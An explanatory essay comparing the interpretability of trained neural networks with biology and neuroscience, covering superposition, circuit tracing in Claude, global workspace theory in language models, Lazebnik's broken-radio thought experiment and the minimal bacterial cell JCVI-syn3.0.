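# Biology and neuroscience as models for the study of trained neural networks

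## What is being compared, and what would count as understanding it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the parts and computations inside it. Researchers in the field take much of their vocabulary from the life sciences. They search for circuits, switch parts off to see what changes, and some call their work the biology or neuroscience of artificial networks. Biologists and neuroscientists have long taken apart systems that nobody designed, and we can check the comparison against their successes and instructive failures.

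### Trained networks

An artificial neural network performs many simple arithmetic operations in sequence. Its smallest part is the unit, which many papers call a neuron. A unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. A language model takes in text as numbers, passes them through its layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word.

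Nobody chooses a language model's weights directly. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how researchers start with random values, then give the model a great deal of text and the single task of predicting the next word of any snippet. After each of trillions of attempts, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Large models have billions or even trillions of these adjustable numbers.

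Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that engineers can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that after training the network consists of millions of weights. The code fixes the layout of the layers, the training objective and the rule for updating the weights, but it contains no procedure for telling a cat from a dog. Whatever procedure the trained network uses arose because it reduced errors on the training examples, and it exists only in the weights. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared this to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

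### Features and superposition

Researchers can start by recording what each unit responds to, and sometimes this works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. But many units are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and units that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models. So researchers usually look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activity that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or output. For example, the activations of two units are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and a feature is an arrow on that plane, which may or may not line up with either unit's axis. Elhage and colleagues say they have no fully satisfactory definition of a feature.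 They provisionally define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably give a unit of its own, and they acknowledge that this is slightly circular.

Their explanation for the mixed-up units is superposition: the network stores more features than it has units, so one unit takes part in many features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose that two units must represent red, green and blue. Give each colour an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

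- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

Storing a mixture means multiplying each arrow by the amount of its colour and adding the results. Reading a colour back means measuring how far the stored point lies along that colour's arrow, then using a ReLU to turn negative values into zero.

| Colours present | Activity of the two units | Read back as red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
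| Red at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 0.67, blue at 0.67 | (0.33, 0) | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single colour exactly. With two colours, it recovers the right ones at half strength, and a better decoder could restore the amounts, since no other pair produces the same point. With three, the scheme fails because salmon pink lands on the same point as dark red, and white on the same point as black, so no decoder can tell them apart. The scheme is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

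Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The experiments used toy networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much would generalise to real networks. A unit that responds to several features is also weaker evidence of overlap than it seems. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition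 in Neural Networks* that when two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the units, both units respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo superposition by rewriting activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the colour example, it would receive thousands of points on the plane, without colour names, and would have to find the three arrows by itself. The researcher could then compare its answer with the known arrows. A real network has no such ground truth, meaning no independently known list of correct features, so researchers judge the dictionary indirectly, for instance by how well a description in words predicts when a feature is active. Shi and colleagues warn that a feature can score well on this test even if the network makes no use of it.

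To find out whether the network does use it, researchers intervene. In ablation, they remove or silence a part, such as a unit or a feature, and measure how the output changes. An ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the part did nothing, because in some cases other parts have taken over the job of the one that was switched off, which is called "self-repair". If several connected parts turn out to carry out one computation together, researchers call them a circuit.

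### Neurons

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses. Most neurons pass signals on as spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses, so a stronger input produces more spikes rather than bigger ones. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, each with inputs from about 10,000 others on average, according to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*. A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs as a neuron does, but otherwise has little in common with one.

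Neuroscientists usually describe what a neuron responds to by showing an animal the same stimulus several times, counting the neuron's spikes in short time windows, and averaging the counts into a firing rate. The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region and pattern of visual input that changes its firing. For a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, the receptive field might be a bright bar at one angle in one small patch of the scene. A description of a neuron's receptive field is about the closest equivalent in neuroscience to the claim that a unit in a trained network represents a feature.

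A connectome is a map of every neuron in all or part of a nervous system and of the connections between them. For an artificial network, the file of weights already provides the equivalent map. Researchers also know how every unit behaves, what rule trained the network and which examples it saw, which *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) calls its "entire developmental experience". Neuroscientists have no comparable information about any brain.

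### Explained variance and the noise ceiling

In both fields researchers build models of a system's responses and need a score for them. The usual one is explained variance, the share of the variation in a response that a model predicts:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions ÷ variance of the responses)

Suppose a neuron fires 2, 4, 6 and 8 spikes in response to four pictures. The mean is 5, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is 5. A model that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 is off by one spike on two pictures, so its mean squared error is 0.5 and its score is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A model that predicts 5 every time scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. Some papers replace the mean squared error with the variance of the errors, a variant that *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) discusses.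 This variant ignores a constant offset, so predictions of 12, 14, 16 and 18 spikes would score 1.

The example assumed that the neuron fires the same number of spikes whenever the same picture appears, but real neurons vary from one showing to the next. If the four averages stay at 2, 4, 6 and 8 but the count on each showing varies around its average with a variance of 5, the total variance is 10, half from the pictures and half from noise. Even a model that predicts all four averages exactly then has a mean squared error of 5 on single showings and scores only 0.5. This limit is called the noise ceiling, the highest score any model can achieve given the trial-to-trial variability. The imperfect model from before now has an error of 5.5 and scores 0.45, and dividing that score by the ceiling gives 0.9 again.

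Neuroscientists therefore often report the share of the explainable variance that a model captures. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) recorded from mouse V1 and tested their models on 500 pictures, each repeated up to ten times. An artificial network captured 0.73 of the explainable variance, while a linear-nonlinear model, an older and much simpler kind, captured 0.31. These figures need some care because they cover only neurons with reliable responses, 14,504 of the 29,608 recorded, and because the explainable variance is itself an estimate. One way to estimate it, described in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, is to show each stimulus 20 times and use the response to one showing to predict the average of the other 19. The issue hardly arises for most artificial networks, because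 the same input gives the same activations every time, apart from rounding differences.

### Tests of understanding

Accurately predicting a system's output on new inputs is one sign of understanding it. A harder test is to predict the effects of interventions, such as what the system will output once a given feature is turned off. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest level requires that some decoder can read the feature from the activity better than a guess made without the activity. The highest requires an account that predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to.

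Engineers would ask for a more practical test of understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) take one from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. They also consider a second test, that someone understands a brain region if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for a synthetic part to replace it.

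The remaining test comes from the vision researcher David Marr and asks for a description at several levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) listed four, but the version in general use, from Marr's book *Vision* (1982), has three. At the level of computation, for example, a cash register adds prices, because a bill should come to the same total whatever the order of the goods. Its algorithm might be to add digit by digit from the right and carry. Its physical implementation could be gears or transistors. Engineers know all three levels of a microprocessor because they designed it.

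The levels only loosely constrain one another. Many algorithms add numbers correctly, so a perfect record of a cash register's totals does not show which one it uses. This is non-identifiability, in which several accounts of a system's internals fit the same evidence equally well. A list of the register's parts does not identify the algorithm either. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that a mechanism includes both the algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out, and that describing either alone is not enough. It seems fair to hold mechanistic interpretability to that standard, since the field is named for mechanisms.

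In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Marr's co-author Poggio added learning and evolution to the list of levels, above computation. He argued that people who know how to train a recognition system can reproduce the ability in a machine without understanding the algorithm it ends up with. Language models came about in much this way, but knowing how to train them may not amount to understanding them. Joel Leibo, whose objection Poggio printed with the paper, did not see how anyone could give a complete description of a complex system at the level of learning.

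A person can pass the tests of prediction and replacement for a trained image classifier without understanding it at Marr's level of the algorithm. Anyone with the weights can run the network on a new picture and get its answer exactly, for an explained variance of 1. They can also swap any layer for a copy without changing anything. Yet Lillicrap and Kording, writing about networks for which they had this kind of complete description, said that beyond gesturing at the weights and elementary operations they could not say how such a network classifies an image as a cat or a dog. Swapping in a copy arguably shows no understanding, since the copy is as opaque as the original, but the same objection applies in neuroscience, where the model that best predicts a brain area is often a large trained network. Engineers can also often repair a damaged network by training it a little longer, without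 finding out what the damaged part did.

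## How interpretability researchers came to call their work biology

In 2020, most interpretability work aimed for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI (2020) proposed starting with single units, and even single weights. They asked what would happen if people took these seriously as objects of study and spent thousands of hours tracing every unit and its connections.

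### Zooming in

Their precedent was the microscope. It let people see cells, and the study of cells became a new field with its own questions, which was more than a careful version of zoology. Olah and colleagues wondered whether new ways of visualising units had brought deep learning to a similar, if more modest, turning point. They modelled their main claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839:

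- Features are the basic parts of a neural network, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activity.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, which they call universality.

Schwann's first two claims survive in modern cell theory. His third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues mentioned the third claim to explain why they thought strong claims were worth stating even if they might turn out to be false.

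Most of their evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Their strongest example is a family of units that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. When they generated images to activate one of these units as much as possible, the images contained curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated the unit most and tested it on artificial curves. When they rotated a picture, the unit gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started.

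Olah and colleagues also examined the weights. These units get much of their input from simpler curve units in an earlier layer, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, and the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. So a unit becomes active when short pieces of curve, each at the right angle, line up. Negative weights from simpler units with the opposite orientation reduce its activity. Units for circles and spirals take input from the curve units. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve circuit by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the handmade units behaved much like the originals. This is better evidence of understanding than swapping in an opaque copy, because they chose every weight for a reason they could state. They could not rule out that the original units occasionally respond to something else as well.

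"Zoom In" had thinner evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and called that evidence anecdotal. The researchers had seen curve units in four well-known vision networks but had not compared circuits systematically. The biological comparison depends on this claim more than on the paper's other claims. If every species had its own organelles and proteins, the paper points out, biologists might stop studying cells in general and focus on a few important species. OpenAI made a similar choice with Microscope, a public collection of visualisations of nine much-studied vision networks, which it compares to the "model organisms" of biology. If networks have little in common, detailed knowledge of these nine will be of limited use for understanding others.

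Olah and colleagues also wanted people to judge interpretability as a natural science. A claim about a circuit can be shown to be false, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit a weight. When other researchers worried that such work was too qualitative, Olah and colleagues replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. That is a fair reply, though Schwann's work with the microscope also produced a mistaken account of how cells form.

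### Networks as compiled programs

Two years later, in June 2022, Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared the work with the study of something that people do design. A compiler turns a programmer's code into binary instructions, usually without the names that made the code readable. Reverse engineers try to work out what the program does from those instructions. Olah matched the parts up like this:

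| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Weights |
| Processor that runs them | Architecture, meaning the layout of the layers |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Unit or feature |

Olah's argument starts from the number of possible inputs. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30, so nobody can understand a vision network by trying them all. Reverse engineers face the same problem with programs and solve it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description. But an instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless without knowing what x and y stand for, and memory isn't labeled, so the reverse engineer has to work out where each variable begins and ends and what it means. Similarly, a weight makes sense only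 to someone who knows what it connects. Olah concluded that finding understandable features is arguably the central task of the field.

The two comparisons set different expectations. A biologist with a microscope expects to find different kinds of things and can make progress by describing some of them well. A reverse engineer expects to find variables and exact operations on them, and in principle the work ends with an account that holds for every input. In the curve circuit, for example, many smaller weights remained unexplained. A biologist might reasonably leave them for later, but a reverse engineer would see them as part of the program that still has to be explained.

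Comparing a network to a program also assumes more. A reverse engineer knows that there is something to recover because the program's author chose its variables. Nobody chose a network's features, and Olah stated as an assumption that a network works on a collection of separate, understandable features. He saw some reason to hope this holds, because functions such as the ReLU often encourage features to line up with single units, much as processors that operate on whole bytes encourage programmers to keep one thing in each byte. He compared the many units that don't fit this pattern to a program with a strange memory layout. He expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, but noted that people often come to understand programs as large as an operating system.

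Researchers could compare their work to both biology and reverse engineering. *Zoom In* already described reading algorithms off the weights, which is closer to reverse engineering than to microscopy.

### Features as cells

By 2025 Olah was at Anthropic, where he and his colleagues studied the company's lightweight commercial model from October 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a paper titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They justified the title by comparing training with evolution, since both follow simple principles and produce intricate mechanisms. They also proposed that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of organisms. In a note, they cautioned against taking this comparison too literally, because cells are well defined and the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

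"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" compares its map of how features interact to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of the brain. The map, called an attribution graph, shows which features led to one output on one prompt and how strongly each influenced the next. It covers much less than a connectome or a file of the model's weights because it records only the routes that mattered for that prompt.

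Claude is a transformer, a type of network that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method for making the graphs and used it on an 18-layer language model. The steps are:

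1. Train an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from features, only a few of which are active at once. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the layers compute instead of rewriting the activity at one point. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features.
2. Label the features by reading the passages of text that activate them.
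3. Run one prompt. Copy the attention patterns from the original model, and add "error nodes" to make up the difference wherever the transcoder's output is wrong.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output, and draw the result as a graph.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that contributed little to the output.
6. Group features with related meanings by hand.

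In one of the paper's examples, Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the "Texas" features to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut, with direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

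This graph describes the replacement model, and Claude itself might work differently. So Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Claude by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activity, which is a stronger intervention than switching them off. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of "Texas", and the model answered "Sacramento".

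The swap is the most convincing of these tests because the researchers can predict the specific new answer it should produce. Changes in the activity of other features are weaker evidence. The researchers hold activity at set values up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and rely most on the model's output.

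Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. The published examples are successes, and each explains a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew information from one word rather than another. The researchers warn that looking for a dangerous mechanism and finding none would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, since they could easily have missed it.

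### What people mean by biology

The description soon reached general readers. Will Douglas Heaven's article "The new biologists", in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue, describes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who study language models as if they were vast living creatures. Josh Batson, who co-wrote Anthropic's biology paper, told Heaven that the work is "very much a biological type of analysis" and not like mathematics or physics.

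People who call the work biology may be making any of three claims:

- Networks grow, and nobody designs them.
- Research on networks has to begin with observation and cataloguing.
- The parts of networks resemble the parts of living things.

The claim about growth has the best support. Batson says language models are grown or evolved, and Wattenberg similarly compared them to tomatoes. This describes the weights well, though not everything else about a network. It settles little about how to study the trained network, because Olah's reverse engineer could accept all of it and still hope to recover a complete program.

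Lindsey and colleagues defend observation as a research strategy. They argue that interpretability has no settled concepts yet, and that descriptive work prepared the way for many conceptual advances in biology. They add that networks may contain mechanisms nobody would think to test for. In one experiment they gave Claude the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected the rhyme to emerge only at the end of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They interpret this as planning, though they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

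MIT Technology Review describes another surprising result from Anthropic. Claude agrees that bananas are yellow and denies that they are red, and the researchers found that one part of the model supplies the colour while another supplies the judgement that "Bananas are yellow" is true. A researcher who assumed that Claude checks both statements against a single store of facts would have designed the wrong experiment. Batson compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, where it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

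These cases are good reasons to look before forming a hypothesis, but they don't show that research has to begin this way. Lindsey and colleagues did not register their expectations in advance, so their surprise is hard to check. They also accept that simpler tools may be enough once someone has a hypothesis to test. And long observation doesn't guarantee a theory. According to The Transmitter, one neuroscientist told colleagues that her field is over 100 years old and still has no general theory of the brain.

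The claim that the parts are alike is the weakest. Different microscopes will show the same cell membrane, but the features in an attribution graph depend partly on the transcoder the researchers trained, and Lindsey and colleagues doubt that transcoders of this kind are the best tool in the long run. They did find a resemblance in how features connect. "Dallas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". Biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop and often find it in living systems. But a pattern this simple could well arise in many kinds of network, whatever their parts are like.

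### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

A network and a brain could also organise information in similar ways, even if their parts differ. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, who was second author on the biology paper, and other researchers at Anthropic argued for such a likeness in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They began with a theory of the brain and asked whether a language model fits it, so their work is also a counterexample to the idea that all such research must start from a catalogue.

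According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. People become aware of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace from which many of these processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so contents compete to get in. The theory concerns access consciousness, meaning the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has subjective experience. They list five properties of consciously accessible information:

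- People can report it in words.
- They can deliberately bring it to mind and dismiss it.
- They use it for step-by-step reasoning.
- They can apply it flexibly to many tasks.
- It makes up only a small part of what the brain processes.

To look for something similar in Claude, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Call this list h. A small change to h in a middle layer alters the final layer's list at the same position and at later ones, and so alters which tokens the model is likely to produce. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

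J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(middle layer, position t), for all t′ at or after t

They multiply the middle layer's activity by J, then apply the model's final step to get a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words this activity tends to make the model say, now or later.

The averaging separates a general tendency from effects specific to one prompt. If a small change in one direction raises the score of "France" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three prompts, the average is 0.5, so the lens links that direction to "France". If the effects were 1.5, −1.4 and −0.1, the average would be 0 and the lens would show no link, despite the strong effect in the first prompt. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the patterns of activity that can be formed by adding a few of these word directions together. They admit that the limit on the number of directions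 is somewhat arbitrary.

In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but in its middle layers the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens finds only patterns that the model can put into words, so it is no surprise that the J-space has the first property, reportability. Whether it had the other four was an open question, and Gurnee and colleagues report evidence for all of them. In Anthropic's example of flexible use, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning.

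They also predicted that if the words a model is disposed to say guide its silent reasoning too, changing what it would say should change what it does. To test this, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Ablating the new J-space patterns largely reversed the improvement, which suggests that it depended on those patterns and was not simply ethical training spreading from one setting to another.

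Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge large differences from the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate processors for different inputs. In the brain theory, the workspace broadcasts its contents back to the processors through loops, whereas the broadcast they describe happens in a single pass through the layers. They saw some competition for a place in the J-space, but they don't know whether it resembles "ignition", the sharp competitive process by which information enters the workspace in the brain. The lens also has a practical weakness, which is that its basic form misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

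Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its paper about global workspaces in language models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, as neuroscientists who developed and tested the global workspace theory of the brain with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), grew out of several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The paper was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. This probably improved the paper, but it also means that Dehaene and Naccache were assessing work that they had influenced and that applies their own theory.

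Gurnee and colleagues note that not all neuroscientists accept that theory. Finding a workspace in a language model would not show that the human brain has one. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example of the lens on an openly available model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

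## Molecular biology: Lazebnik's radio and a cell with 473 genes

Interpretability researchers who borrow biologists' methods assume that those methods lead to understanding. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, doubted that they do. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and his colleagues were publishing about 10,000 papers on it each year. An older scientist, David Papermaster, told him that every field he had watched developed in much the same way. A few people work slowly on an obscure problem until someone makes a surprising discovery. Many others then rush into the field and build models that seem to explain everything. Later the models fail, as do most of the promised drugs, but researchers keep publishing papers, many of which contradict one another. Lazebnik described this stage as a paradox in which "the more facts we learn the less we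 understand the process we study". His example was p53, a tumour-suppressing protein whose role seemed only to get more mysterious as the number of publications about it passed 23,000.

### The broken radio

Lazebnik's mathematics teacher had advised him to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken old transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway. He imagined biologists trying to repair it knowing only that it was a box that should play music.

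The biologists would first get funding to buy many identical working radios. They would open them and sort the parts by shape, size and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and examine the ones that malfunctioned. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which the biologists name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. An engineer would presumably see two aerials for different wavebands. Each experiment gave a correct result, but the biologists named each part only for how badly the radio played without it.

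Eventually the biologists have catalogued every part and connection, and they know what happens when they remove each one. If the fault is a single burnt component, they can find and replace it. But the radio also has adjustable parts, and if several are out of tune, the biologists can't tell from how those parts look or how they are connected. Lazebnik was nearly certain that a trained repairman could still fix the radio.

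Lazebnik thought the difference was in the language each field uses. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with arrows. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the value of each component, so engineers can recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. Lazebnik wanted biologists to learn a formal, quantitative language of this kind. Some objected that cells are too complex for engineering methods, and he replied that a method that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. Others said that biologists know too little to describe cells formally. He answered that a formal description shows people what to measure. Biochemists, for example, have discovered enzymes because measured reaction rates disagreed with calculated ones.

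This was a thought experiment, and Lazebnik admitted that it might exaggerate how helpless purely experimental methods are. Jonas and Kording later tried a real version on a microprocessor. His remedy is only half useful for trained networks. The weights already give researchers a complete quantitative diagram, but researchers can't look at part of it and recognize an amplifier, as an engineer can.

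### Circuits that nobody designed

Engineers can recognise an amplifier partly because other engineers build amplifiers in a few standard ways. Evolution follows no such conventions. *Learning Biology from the Radio* (Schultz, 2023) describes how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used mutation and selection to evolve physical circuits that would oscillate at a set frequency. They allowed no capacitors, which engineers normally use to control timing. Half of the runs came within 1% of the target frequency, but the circuits resembled no known oscillator, and simulations of them failed to oscillate. The physical circuits also stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope that was measuring them, or even a nearby soldering iron. Bird and Layzell eventually realised that they had evolved a radio, which used a long printed track on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up oscillations from a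 nearby computer.

Schultz, who trained as an electrical engineer before moving into biology, points out that the engineers resorted to unplugging parts, much like Lazebnik's biologists. Once they recognised the circuit as a radio, they quickly found all of a radio's parts. He agrees with Lazebnik that engineers' descriptions are a good start, but he thinks biology will need its own language, because biological circuits interact in obscure ways and don't always have a well-defined function.

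Training is also a search that can find solutions no engineer would think of. But a network is easier to study than Bird and Layzell's circuit, because whatever trick it uses must be in its weights and its input, not in a soldering iron across the room.

In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, the biologist Kamoun (2017) objected that Lazebnik had left out history. He imagined aliens who understand a smartphone's electronics perfectly but can't work out why the top row of its keyboard starts with QWERTY. They find the answer only after comparing many phones, including some with the French AZERTY layout, and coming across old typewriters in an antique shop. Organisms likewise carry leftovers from their ancestors. This is a good objection to the idea that a circuit diagram can explain everything about an organism, but it matters less for Lazebnik's own test, since a person can repair a phone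 without knowing the keyboard's history.

Kamoun also argued that biologists can often do without deep understanding. They can edit a genome much as a programmer writes an app without knowing the phone's electronics, and compare species to make educated guesses about which edits will work. The risk is that an edit has effects elsewhere. *Engineering is evolution* contrasts organisms with rockets. Different experts can design a rocket's fuel and navigation system separately, but a small mutation can have wide effects in an organism because its levels of organisation are so interconnected. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* defends a more modest use of engineering, in which biologists analyse an organism as if someone had designed it, to understand the logic of its parts, without believing that anyone did.

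### A cell with 473 genes

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues set out to build a cell so simple that they could find out what every gene did. They started from a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that lives in mammals and has only 901 genes. At first they relied mostly on what biologists already knew, plus limited experimental data, to choose which genes to delete. They divided the design into eight segments and tested each one in a cell whose other seven segments were intact. Only one of the eight produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

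Hutchison and colleagues then improved their main experiment, which resembles shooting at radios. A transposon is a piece of DNA that inserts itself into a genome, usually disrupting any gene it lands in. The researchers introduced transposons into a large population of bacteria and found about 30,000 different insertions among the survivors. They classed a gene as essential if it had almost no insertions. They then let the cells multiply for more than 40 generations, so that fast growers crowded out slow ones. Some genes had insertions before this growth but not after it, which meant that cells could live without them but grew more slowly. The researchers called these genes quasi-essential. They counted 240 essential genes, 229 quasi-essential and 432 nonessential. Their first design had failed partly because the earlier data did not separate quasi-essential genes from nonessential ones.

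The next design kept the quasi-essential genes and removed about 90% of the nonessential ones. Each of the eight segments now produced living cells when tested separately, though one needed a correction to grow well. All eight combined did not, mainly because of redundancy. Suppose genes A and B both do the same essential job. A cell that loses either gene survives, so both look nonessential, but a cell that loses both dies. If A is in one segment and B in another, testing the segments separately won't reveal this. Self-repair causes the same difficulty for researchers who ablate parts of a network.

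The researchers restored some genes, repeated the transposon experiment and removed others. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes and a smaller genome than any independently growing cell found in nature. Its population doubles about every 180 minutes, compared with 60 for the original. The researchers could not give a specific function for 149 of its genes, nearly a third. They knew the general type of protein that 84 of these encode. For example, they could tell that a protein transported something across the cell membrane, but not what it transported. They could not reliably assign even a general function to the other 65.

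Some progress since then has come from thinking like an engineer. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, asked which functions a cell must have and looked for genes that could supply them. Later counts are lower, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| Count | Cell | Genes counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchison and colleagues, 2016 | syn3.0 | No specific function known | 149 |
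| Hutchison and colleagues, 2016 | syn3.0 | Function completely unknown | 65 |
| Breuer and colleagues, 2019 | syn3A | Protein-coding genes with unclear function | 91 |
| Mushegian and colleagues, 2026 | syn3.0 | Protein-coding genes still without a predicted function | 50–60 |

Breuer, Earnest and colleagues (2019), in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, studied syn3A, a sturdier version with 493 genes that grows faster and forms more regular cells. So the number of genes with unclear functions fell from 149 to 91 partly because researchers had learned more, and partly because the cell and the categories had changed. Thirty of the 91 were essential.

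The 2026 figure is best compared with the 65. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment of unrecognised membrane transporters and immunity factors*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) compared the sequences and predicted protein shapes of 56 of the remaining genes with those of known proteins, and found useful similarities for 16. These are leads that still need experiments. Several of the proteins are puzzling because they resemble toxins and antitoxins that other bacteria use against invaders, yet syn3.0 grows in a rich medium with no parasites. Some seem to have lost the parts they would need to work as enzymes.

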